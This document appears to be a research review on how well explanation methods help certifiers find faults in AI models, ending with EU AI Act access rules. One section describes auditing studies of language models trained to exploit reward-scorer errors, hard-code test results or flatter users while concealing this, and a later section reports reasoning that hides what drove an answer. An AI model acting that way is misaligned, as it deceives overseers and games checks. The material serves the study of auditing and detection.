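In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier that scored very well at recognising horses. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method that traces an output back through the model to the pixels. On some horse pictures, the heatmap highlighted the lower left corner instead of the animal. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had a line of text crediting the source, and the classifier had learned to use that text to identify horses.

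The researchers confirmed this by editing pictures. When they cut out the tag, the classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the output of a neural network trained for the same task hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier labelled the car a horse. These tests don't require an explanation method, but the researchers would have had little reason to try them without the heatmap.

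The neural network had a fault of its own, which the researchers missed when they looked through its heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object. They found it only with a second tool, SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps. One group showed that the network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of the picture, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. The evidence was already in the heatmaps, so a certifier needs a systematic way to go through them as well as a good method for producing them.

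A more serious case arose in medical imaging in 2020, when many teams reported that their models could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The training data combined 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites with more than 112,000 negative images from a single US hospital. A model could therefore use any difference between the two sources as a shortcut.

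Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, or arrows drawn on the image. The researchers also trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive. It altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers. To confirm the finding, the researchers swapped markers between positive and negative images. This shifted the predictions in the expected direction, and by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

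In this case, an ordinary test had already shown that something was wrong, because the models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. The explanations showed what had gone wrong, which helps a developer fix the model, but a certifier could have refused approval on the test result alone.

DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing at new hospitals is not enough, because some shortcuts work there too. Their networks could tell a patient's sex from an X-ray at both the original hospitals and the new ones. If men tested positive more often at both, a model could gain accuracy by recognising men, and testing at the new hospitals would not reveal the shortcut.

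Researchers can also find shortcuts in a dataset without explaining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses models called "detectives". Each checks for one shortcut, such as image sharpness, so researchers must already suspect a shortcut to test for it. If a detective can separate positive X-rays from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, and none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

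In a later audit, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five systems that classify skin lesions. They used a generative model to alter photographs of lesions so that the classifier's output changed, and physicians described the differences without a preset list of features. The classifiers responded to pigmentation, as dermatologists do, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

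These altered photographs are counterfactual explanations. The classifier responds differently to them, which partly checks the explanation. But a photograph may change in several ways at once, so showing which change caused the different response takes a further experiment. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that the approach could readily extend to radiology and pathology. Each new field would need its own specialists to read the images, which makes the test expensive for a certifier.

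These cases show that explanations can expose faults nobody suspected, but not how often they do. Researchers have much more reason to publish a heatmap that revealed a model's reliance on a source tag than the many that revealed no fault.

### Planted faults

To estimate how often explanations work, researchers need models with known faults. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, introduced tests with contaminated training data, contaminated models and unsuitable inputs. Feature attributions could reveal a shortcut in the training data when the tester knew what to look for. However, a model's heatmaps for unfamiliar kinds of input sometimes looked much like those of a model trained on such inputs, so someone judging by eye could miss that the inputs were unsuitable for the model.

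In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) then asked what happens when the tester does not know about the shortcut. They trained a model to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, and added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. In other versions they used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead, and they repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as faulty if adding one of these signals to unrelated images produced the associated answer more than 85% of the time.

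They scored each heatmap by its similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the planted signal, with 1 meaning identical. On the hand X-rays, four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the tag, but only between 0.13 and 0.21 for the blur. A heatmap can highlight a tag because it is a small object in one place, but blur is a property of the whole background, so it is unclear what a heatmap of it should look like.

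The methods also raised false alarms. When the researchers showed tagged X-rays to a model that correctly ignored the tag, the heatmaps still resembled the ideal heatmap for a faulty model, with similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61. A certifier who rejected every model whose heatmap highlighted a tag would reject some good ones.

For the unknown fault, the researchers used images without the tag and compared the faulty model's heatmaps with a sound model's. They concluded that the methods would not alert anyone to the fault. The scores are less clear, because the heatmaps did differ: for three of the four methods the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. But a certifier has only one model to examine and could not see this difference without a sound version to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues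 that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. If that detection also depends on comparing faulty and sound models, a certifier would have the same difficulty.

An experiment by Adebayo and colleagues gives better evidence. They asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one group that the model might rely on a spurious signal and gave the other group no warning. The table shows the median answers.

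| Explanation shown | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation were less keen on the faulty model than people who saw none, so the explanations raised some doubt. But only participants who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a model responds to a concept the tester has chosen, such as floppy ears, so it will not detect a striped pattern unless somebody thinks to test for stripes.

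The participants do not fully represent a certifier's specialists, since only 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 were unfamiliar with the subject. A radiologist might have noticed more. On the other hand, the planted signals were crude and the models relied on them heavily, whereas real shortcuts can be much subtler.

A certifier can also miss a fault by choosing cases to explain that don't contain it. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that participants in many studies see only cases that contain the fault, which makes explanations look more useful than they would be in practice. If a tag appears on 1% of X-rays and a certifier looks at heatmaps for 50 X-rays chosen at random, the chance that none of them has a tag is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

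### Commercial tools on credit models

FinRegLab, a US non-profit that studies financial technology, worked with Stanford researchers to test tools that lenders can buy. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested tools from seven companies, along with some open-source ones, on the same set of credit models. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs, and the data came from a US credit bureau.

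The first task concerned the reasons US lenders must give refused applicants. For 3,000 such applicants, each tool had to identify the four inputs that did most to cause the refusal. The researchers then changed those inputs in the applicant's favour and checked whether this lowered the predicted risk of default more than changing random or closely correlated inputs did. They also checked whether the model would refuse other applicants with similar values for those four inputs.

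The best tools passed both tests, even on complex models. All of them used SHAP and chose the inputs that had raised the predicted risk the most. Tools that used LIME, or that ranked SHAP values by size regardless of direction, did well on simple models but poorly on complex ones. Direction matters because an input with a large effect on the score, such as a long credit history, cannot be a reason for refusal if the effect was favourable. Some tools did no better than picking inputs at random.

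The second task concerned discrimination. A lender can find out that a model approves fewer minority applicants by counting approvals, without an explanation method. The better tools added a list of inputs that accounted for much of the gap. When the researchers gave these inputs the same distribution in both groups, the gap shrank considerably.

The list was not much help in repairing the model, because removing the few inputs that contributed most did little to improve fairness and made the predictions markedly worse. Automated methods that optimised for accuracy and fairness together found better models, probably because they considered far more inputs. A regulator who wants to know whether a fairer model was available would therefore learn more from these methods than from a ranking of inputs.

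Blattner and colleagues did not plant any faults, so they could compare the tools with one another and with random choices but could not tell whether a tool had identified the true causes. The data provider had also masked some of the inputs' names, and an expert cannot tell whether a model's reliance on "input 212" is suspicious.

### Hidden behaviour in language models

Large language models are harder to examine because they can do so many things that a certifier may not know what kind of fault to expect. Researchers have responded with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden bad behavior and others try to find out what it is.

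In the best-known game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Three of four teams discovered it. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the three successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. With only one failure among four teams, it is unclear how much the interpretability tools contributed, and the data may have helped the successful teams most.

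In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the game on a scale that allows comparisons. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The investigator was an AI agent that could always chat with the model and sometimes had one extra tool. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

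With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best three tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, such as the beginnings of texts for the tested model to complete, and did not look inside the tested model. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession.

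Interpretability did help with particular behaviours. One model was selectively sceptical of AI regulation. The agent noticed this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label. The autoencoder showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about those subjects. But with two of the prompt-writing tools, the agent noticed the scepticism in 15 of 16 attempts.

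Sometimes the tool produced relevant evidence, but the agent could not use it. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features about competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable agent, or a programmer, might have made the connection, so some of these failures may be due more to the investigator than to the tool.

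Some of the test models may also barely show the behaviour that investigators are meant to find, which would make it hard to detect. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, apparently the smaller versions that accompany the benchmark. Only 7 showed their supposed behaviour in more than half of the relevant tests and clearly more often than an unmodified model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that results in such games vary with how the researchers trained the fault into the model, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to faults that arise naturally.

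### When the model explains itself

A language model can also describe its own reasons, which may make other explanation methods unnecessary. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by training 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those pieces. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some had no training in explaining it, and some confidently described a different rule.

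An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. The table shows how often its predictions were right.

| Investigator's information | Truthful explanations | No explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's own explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Plus RelP, a gradient-based attribution method | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
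| Plus a sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Plus circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when its answers were truthful but slightly worsened results when they were not. A certifier cannot know in advance whether a model will be truthful, so the strongest argument for attribution here is that RelP helped by a similar amount in both cases. The more elaborate methods, which are meant to describe the model's internal features or circuits, gave no reliable benefit.

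RelP was better at showing which inputs mattered than at revealing the exact rule. It raised the investigator's score on identifying inputs from 61.6% to 78.4% for models without explanations. The score combines how many of the relevant inputs the investigator named with how many of its answers were correct. For a credit model, that could be enough to reveal that the model uses postcode, even if the certifier still didn't know at what income postcode stopped mattering.

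The advantage also shrank as the investigator saw more decisions. With only three, RelP improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points for models that gave no explanation or a misleading one. This suggests that a certifier who can query a model thousands of times would gain less from attribution than one with a handful of examples, although the models tested were small and followed simple rules.

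### An auditor that only asks questions

A recent experiment on medical models shows how much queries alone can reveal. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability. They made 24 faulty copies. Some underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. A typical subgroup fault would lower a predicted risk of 50% to about 27%.

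GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could submit any patient's details to a model and see the prediction, but nothing else. It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits of the faulty copies, and the only fault it missed was the weakest of the reversed risk factors. A conventional program written for the purpose found all 24 faults.

The auditor also wrote a global explanation of each model, in the form of a formula that imitated it. The formulas were very accurate, but they had a median of 128 terms, too many for a doctor to take in at a glance. The researchers also gave the auditor the internal parameters of two of the neural networks, but this hardly improved the formulas.

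False alarms were the main weakness. In 21 of 24 audits of sound models, the auditor reported at least one problem. Across all the audits, 60% of the checkable reports failed a test that the researchers had set in advance. Most of these described real but small effects, while 15% of all checkable reports described something that the researchers could not find in the model. The auditor listed the planted fault first in 68 of the 69 successful attempts, but on sound models the first item was often wrong. Liu and Yang suggest that a program should check every report against the model before a person reads it.

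The auditor's instructions listed the three kinds of problem to report, and the researchers wrote the program knowing what they had planted. A certifier may not have this information. The experiment therefore shows that a search works well when the examiner knows the type of fault but not its location. It does not show whether a search would find a type of fault that nobody had thought of.

### How much the examiner has to suspect

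Explanation methods are most reliable when the examiner already has a specific suspicion, but they are also least needed then, because the examiner can test the suspicion directly by changing the suspect input. When the examiner knows only the type of fault, an automated search that repeatedly queries the model works well for models with a few dozen inputs, and attribution helps most when the examiner can run only a few queries.

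An explanation can provide the first clue to a fault that nobody suspected, as happened with the source tag. This is most likely when the fault is in one visible place, the examined cases contain it, and the reader knows the subject well enough to find it odd. Explanations are likely to miss diffuse faults, such as those involving blur or sharpness. A strange heatmap justifies a direct experiment, whose result can support a refusal to certify on its own.

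Knowing where the data came from can also raise suspicion of a fault, and finding out takes less work than applying an explanation method. Anyone who knew that the positive and negative COVID-19 images came from different places could have guessed that the models would learn to tell the places apart. DeGrave and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report how they collected and processed their images, so that experts can predict such shortcuts. Certifiers usually have to ask developers for this history, and a certifier with limited time should probably do so before asking for heatmaps.

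## Can a certifier rely on an explanation that the developer supplies?

Certifiers tend to take the developer's evidence as correct, but even an honest developer's explanation can mislead them. Two people can correctly apply standard methods to the same model and reach different conclusions.

### One refusal, two main reasons

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant 4 points for every €1,000 of annual income and deducts 20 points for each missed payment. The pass mark is 130. Someone with an income of €30,000 and three missed payments gets 120 − 60 = 60 points, so the bank refuses the loan.

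SHAP measures each input's contribution against a baseline, usually the average for a reference group. In a model this simple, the contribution is the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. The developer could reasonably compare this applicant with all applicants, or only with other first-time borrowers.

| Reference group | Average income | Average missed payments | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payments |
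|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | €45,000 | 2 | 4 × (30 − 45) = −60 | −20 × (3 − 2) = −20 |
| First-time borrowers | €35,000 | 0.4 | 4 × (30 − 35) = −20 | −20 × (3 − 0.4) = −52 |

Both rows are correct, but the main reason is low income in the first and missed payments in the second. An applicant who received the second explanation might clear the missed payments, but that would raise the score only to 120, which is still too low for approval.

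*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) shows the same effect with artificial data on two population groups. Switching the reference data from one group to the whole dataset moved almost all the attribution from one input to the other.

Changing the method can have a similar effect. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. For most of them, disagreement meant that the methods picked different top inputs, ranked them differently or differed on whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. They did not worry about differences in the numbers themselves, since LIME and SHAP use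 different scales.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time among their 11 highest-ranked words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well when scoring large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But when Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, their correlation was 0.001. Disagreement tended to increase with the number of inputs and perhaps with the complexity of the model, so it may be worst for the models that most need explaining.

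Two explanation methods can give conflicting results without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Deciding which result to act on is difficult. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to choose.

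A certifier could require several methods and ask the developer to account for any conflicts. For a small model, this takes little more than some extra computing time and a specialist to read the results. But agreement between methods can be misleading. In the same experiments, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. A developer who submitted both would provide little more evidence than one who submitted either alone.

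Developers can also train a model so that different explanation methods agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes this to spare users confusion. But after such training, agreement would be weaker evidence that any of the explanations is right. Comparing explanations is more useful if the certifier chooses the methods and picks ones that work differently.

### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the model

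In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a heatmap reflects what a network has learned. In the first, they replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the heatmap. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. The network could memorise those images but did no better than guessing on new ones. A useful heatmap should change substantially in both tests.

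The gradient method and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals, failed because its heatmaps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. The signs of its scores changed as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers, but the outline of the bird in the picture remained visible, so someone judging by eye could have missed the change. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model, produced pictures very similar to some of the heatmaps.

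*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. A certifier should therefore ask the developer to run the test on the product's own model and task instead of relying on a list of approved methods. Randomising the parameters takes little compute, but the label test requires the developer to train a second model. A pass shows only that the explanation depends on the model, and the explanation may still describe the model wrongly.

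### What a correct attribution leaves open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that applies even to exact calculations. It covers every method with two properties, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients:

- **Completeness:** the contributions add up to the gap between the model's output and the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up separate effects, each input gets the contribution it would have on its own.

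The proof also assumes that the input can vary continuously, that the baseline includes some cases unlike the one being explained, and that the type of model is flexible enough. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the last condition.

Under these assumptions, the attribution alone cannot reliably show whether a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score, lower it or leave it unchanged. For any rule that tries to tell two such behaviours apart:

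sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of recognising the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it is absent, both for the least favourable model. If you guess by tossing a coin, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.

The proof relies on SHAP comparing the applicant with people who may be very different. Suppose the applicant earns €30,000. Changing how the model treats incomes of €80,000 can change the attribution for this applicant, even if the model behaves exactly as before near €30,000. Two models can therefore give income the same attribution even though a little more income would help the applicant in one and hurt in the other.

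The theorem shows that such models exist, not that lenders use them, and it doesn't cover models restricted to a linear form, such as the points system above. But Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing at predicting the effect of these changes. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did on images.

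This may be compatible with FinRegLab's finding that the best SHAP-based tools identified inputs that mattered to a refusal, because FinRegLab's test changed four inputs at once. A SHAP chart may be a good list of what sets an applicant apart from others and still be a poor guide to the effect of a small change in one input. To estimate that effect, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly.

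*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs carry much the same information, such as salary and income tax paid, a complete ranking of them cannot be both faithful to the model and stable from one version to the next. Retraining may produce an equally accurate model that relies on tax instead of salary, so a ranking that stays the same would be wrong for at least one version. A certifier therefore can't assume that the developer's explanation will still hold after the next update. The paper offers a template for disclosing this instability, which would warn the certifier but would not make the ranking stable.

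Logic-based explanations don't require a baseline, so they are the same for every reference group. They identify a smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output, whatever values the other inputs take. In the credit example, an income of €30,000 earns 120 points and missed payments can only reduce that, so income alone guarantees a refusal. Three missed payments don't guarantee a refusal, because someone with the same record and an income of €47,500 would pass.

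To find such a set, the developer needs a program that has full access to the model and can reason about every possible combination of input values. This is quick for a single decision tree but often impractical for a large neural network. The guarantee also covers combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history, so the explanation may list more inputs than a reader needs. A decision can also have several smallest sets, so the developer can again choose which one to report.

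### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) asked whether a refused loan applicant could use an explanation to get the decision overturned. They judged decisions by the lender's own standard, under which a refusal is correct if the applicant's true chance of repaying, given the inputs, is too low.

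One paper pairs three explanation methods with common-sense rules. For example, a counterfactual explanation might conflict with the rule that very similar people should get the same decision. The paper proves that even when the rule is right, such a conflict shows only that the model makes a mistake in some case similar to the applicant's, not necessarily in the applicant's own.

The counterexample uses a single input, x, which equals the true probability of repayment. The lender should approve anyone whose x is above 0.5. The faulty model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

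1. An applicant with x = 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, and the lender refuses.
2. A counterfactual shows that the lender would have approved someone with x = 0.26, because the estimate would have been 0.52.
3. The applicant objects that two such similar people should get the same decision.
4. The objection is right, but the lender's mistake is the approval at 0.26. The refusal was correct.

LIME has a similar limit. At x = 0.60 the model's estimate falls as x rises, when it should rise, and a perfectly accurate LIME explanation would show this. Yet the model correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7. The third method, Anchors, can also expose a mistaken decision nearby without showing that the decision being explained is wrong.

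The theorems cover only these three methods and three kinds of common-sense rule. Freiesleben and colleagues expect other methods to fall short too, but have not proved it. They also set aside ethical objections, such as the objection that a lender should not use postcodes at all. An accurate explanation could support that objection directly.

The result is less damaging for certification than for an individual appeal, because a certifier judges the whole model. Evidence of a mistake somewhere near an applicant is a good reason to query the model in that area, and a certifier who finds the wrong approval at 0.26 has found a real fault.

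For single decisions, Freiesleben and colleagues suggest training many models in the same way, varying only choices such as the random seed. Suppose 70 of 100 equally good models refuse an applicant and 30 approve. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so there is at least about a 30% chance that the lender's model is wrong about this person. The estimate assumes that the applicant's data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model. A developer could report such figures in the technical file, but would have to pay to train the extra models.

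### When the developer has an interest in the result

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may sue. The engineers want the most informative explanation, but the bank has a reason to prefer one that nobody can challenge. Because many explanations are technically defensible, the bank can choose a convenient one without breaking any rule.

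A bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. On a standard German credit dataset with 20 inputs, researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when the predictions matched. In one test with breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same type of classifier trained on random labels.

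An outside examiner can reject an explanation that contradicts the model's behaviour. But if two explanations both pass this check, there is no true explanation to compare them with, so the examiner cannot show that the developer chose the wrong one. Developers can also deliberately supply false explanations.

Certification is only partly adversarial. A developer wants the certificate, but it also wants to avoid accidents and lawsuits, and it may need the same certifier's approval for its next product. Bordt and colleagues note that a lasting relationship, unlike a single exchange, gives people a reason to explain truthfully.

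A certification scheme could remove much of the developer's freedom to shape the explanation by setting the method, settings, reference data and sample of cases before anyone sees the results. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) recommends that providers state in advance what readers can and cannot conclude from an explanation.

Both measures take little effort, but a method fixed for every product will work badly for some, as KernelSHAP did for time series. The developer also still chooses the model, which affects the explanation. The paper on explanation cards points out that explanations are useful only under strong assumptions about the model, and that the explanation itself gives no way to check them, so someone would have to test them separately.

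**Reproduction by the certifier** means running the developer's calculation again. The certifier needs access to the model, qualified staff, the reference data, the settings and any random seed. This would catch careless mistakes and explanations that came from a different version of the model, but it wouldn't catch a misleading choice of baseline, because the certifier would be using the same baseline.

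Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the developer's explanations and test the model directly. This is good advice for finding discrimination, but it goes too far if the product will show customers the same explanations, because the certifier then has to check those too.

**Cryptographic proof** is meant for developers who will not reveal their models. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built a system that works in two stages:

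1. The bank publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of model parameters without revealing them.
2. For each applicant, the bank supplies a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the bank computed the explanation correctly from the committed model, and it reveals nothing else about the parameters.

LIME depends on randomly chosen sample points, so the bank and the applicant each contribute a random number to the selection to prevent either from controlling it alone. With the standard version of LIME, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. A version that gives more meaningful explanations for clear-cut cases took almost five minutes.

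The models were tiny by current standards. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, the forests had five or six trees, and the researchers ran the tests on a server with 64 processors. Converting the networks to a suitable number format also reduced accuracy by about 1%. A bank could perhaps accept this for a small credit model, but the experiments don't show how much computation a large language model would need.

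The proof shows that the bank ran LIME as stated, but not that LIME describes the model faithfully. Yadav and colleagues accept that a trustworthy explanation must also be faithful, stable and resistant to manipulation. The commitment may be more useful to a certifier than the explanation, because if the certifier recorded it at approval, anyone could later check that an explanation came from the approved model.

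### When the explanation is the model's own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer could submit this text to show why a system recommended refusing a loan. The text is easy to read, but it may leave out something that changed the answer.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the answer changes to match the hint, they check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran such tests on 12 openly available models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed the answer. Young also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues,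 which found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. All these models predate the current generation, and newer models may have different rates. The variation between models is a reason to test each product separately.

Which text the certifier receives also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer, and compared the preliminary reasoning with the final response. In 55.4% of cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the response did not. In another 11.8%, neither mentioned it. A certifier who saw only the final responses would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of these cases.

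These percentages depend on how researchers count. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A text can also mention a hint that had no effect.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible if the steps it does include contributed to the answer, but a certifier looking for improper influences needs to know about any influences it omits. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a review, notes that models sometimes make a mistake in the written steps and still reach the right answer, without any sign of a correction. In those cases, the written steps can't be a full account of how the model reached its answer.

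Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* cites research in which leading models could answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Its own experiments also found reasoning that omitted important parts of a decision.

Fixing the prompt and settings in advance can at best make a model's written reasoning reproducible, and a cryptographic proof could show only that the model wrote it. Neither shows whether the reasoning reflects what drove the decision. The certifier learns more by changing the input and checking whether the decision changes. If a model refuses an application and its reasoning mentions only income, the certifier still has to test the same application with other postcodes, several times each if the model's answers vary.

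## Could authorities run explanation methods themselves?

To choose the explanation method, the baseline and the cases itself, a certifier needs access to the model. The EU AI Act gives different access rights to notified bodies, market surveillance authorities and the European Commission. The widest rights cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, but the Act does not require anyone to certify these models.

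### What a notified body may demand

A company that sells face recognition software needs a notified body if it has not fully applied harmonised standards. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out the procedure, in which the notified body examines the technical documentation and gets full access to the training, validation and test data, as far as its task requires.

If the documentation leaves doubts, the notified body can make the developer supply more evidence or run more tests. If it is not satisfied with the developer's tests, the notified body must "itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". The annex doesn't define an adequate test, so the notified body could choose an explanation method. Anyone who can test a system can presumably query it, and LIME, KernelSHAP and counterfactual searches need little more than query access.

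A notified body can access the trained model and its "relevant parameters" only if it gives reasons, shows that it needs this access to judge conformity, and has exhausted all other reasonable means. Integrated Gradients and mechanistic interpretability require this access, so the notified body cannot use them until simpler checks have failed.

That order causes little difficulty for a credit model with forty inputs, because an automated search by queries can work well on models of that size. It is harder to defend for face recognition, where a white-box method can often compute a heatmap in a few passes through the network, while LIME may need thousands of queries for one picture. A notified body could argue that weeks of queries are not a "reasonable" means, but the annex is unclear on this point.

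The condition also assumes that the notified body already suspects a fault. If ordinary tests find none, the body has no obvious way to show that those tests were insufficient, even though finding unsuspected faults is the main reason to look inside the model.

Notified bodies have the same rights when they assess medical devices, lifts and the other products in Section A of Annex I. They must also audit the developer periodically after certification and may test the certified system again.

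### What a market surveillance authority may demand

Developers of credit models assess their own products, so the first outsider to examine one may be a market surveillance authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, this authority is normally the national financial supervisor when a bank supplies or uses the system. The supervisor is entitled to the documentation and data sets it needs for its task.

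Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, a market surveillance authority can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to judge conformity and has exhausted the tests it can do with the developer's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. The article does not mention the trained parameters. The code of a learned model may contain only the training procedure and a few lines that load the parameters, so the authority could argue that the code is useless without them. The developer could reply that the legislators named parameters in Annex VII but left them out of Article 74.

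A 2019 EU regulation on product checks also lets market surveillance authorities acquire samples of a product and reverse-engineer them. For software that runs on the developer's servers, a sample might be an account that can submit queries. The safest option for authorities is therefore black-box access combined with the data, which would let them choose their own reference group for SHAP.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises some AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The European Union's 2026 amendment lets the Office order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". In context, "explanations" probably means answers from company staff, though the Office might try to read the word more broadly.

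### What the Commission may demand for general-purpose models

The European Commission's *Article 92* page describes a stronger power, which lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has requested is not enough to judge compliance. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult the member states' board, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, this power has applied since 2 August 2026.

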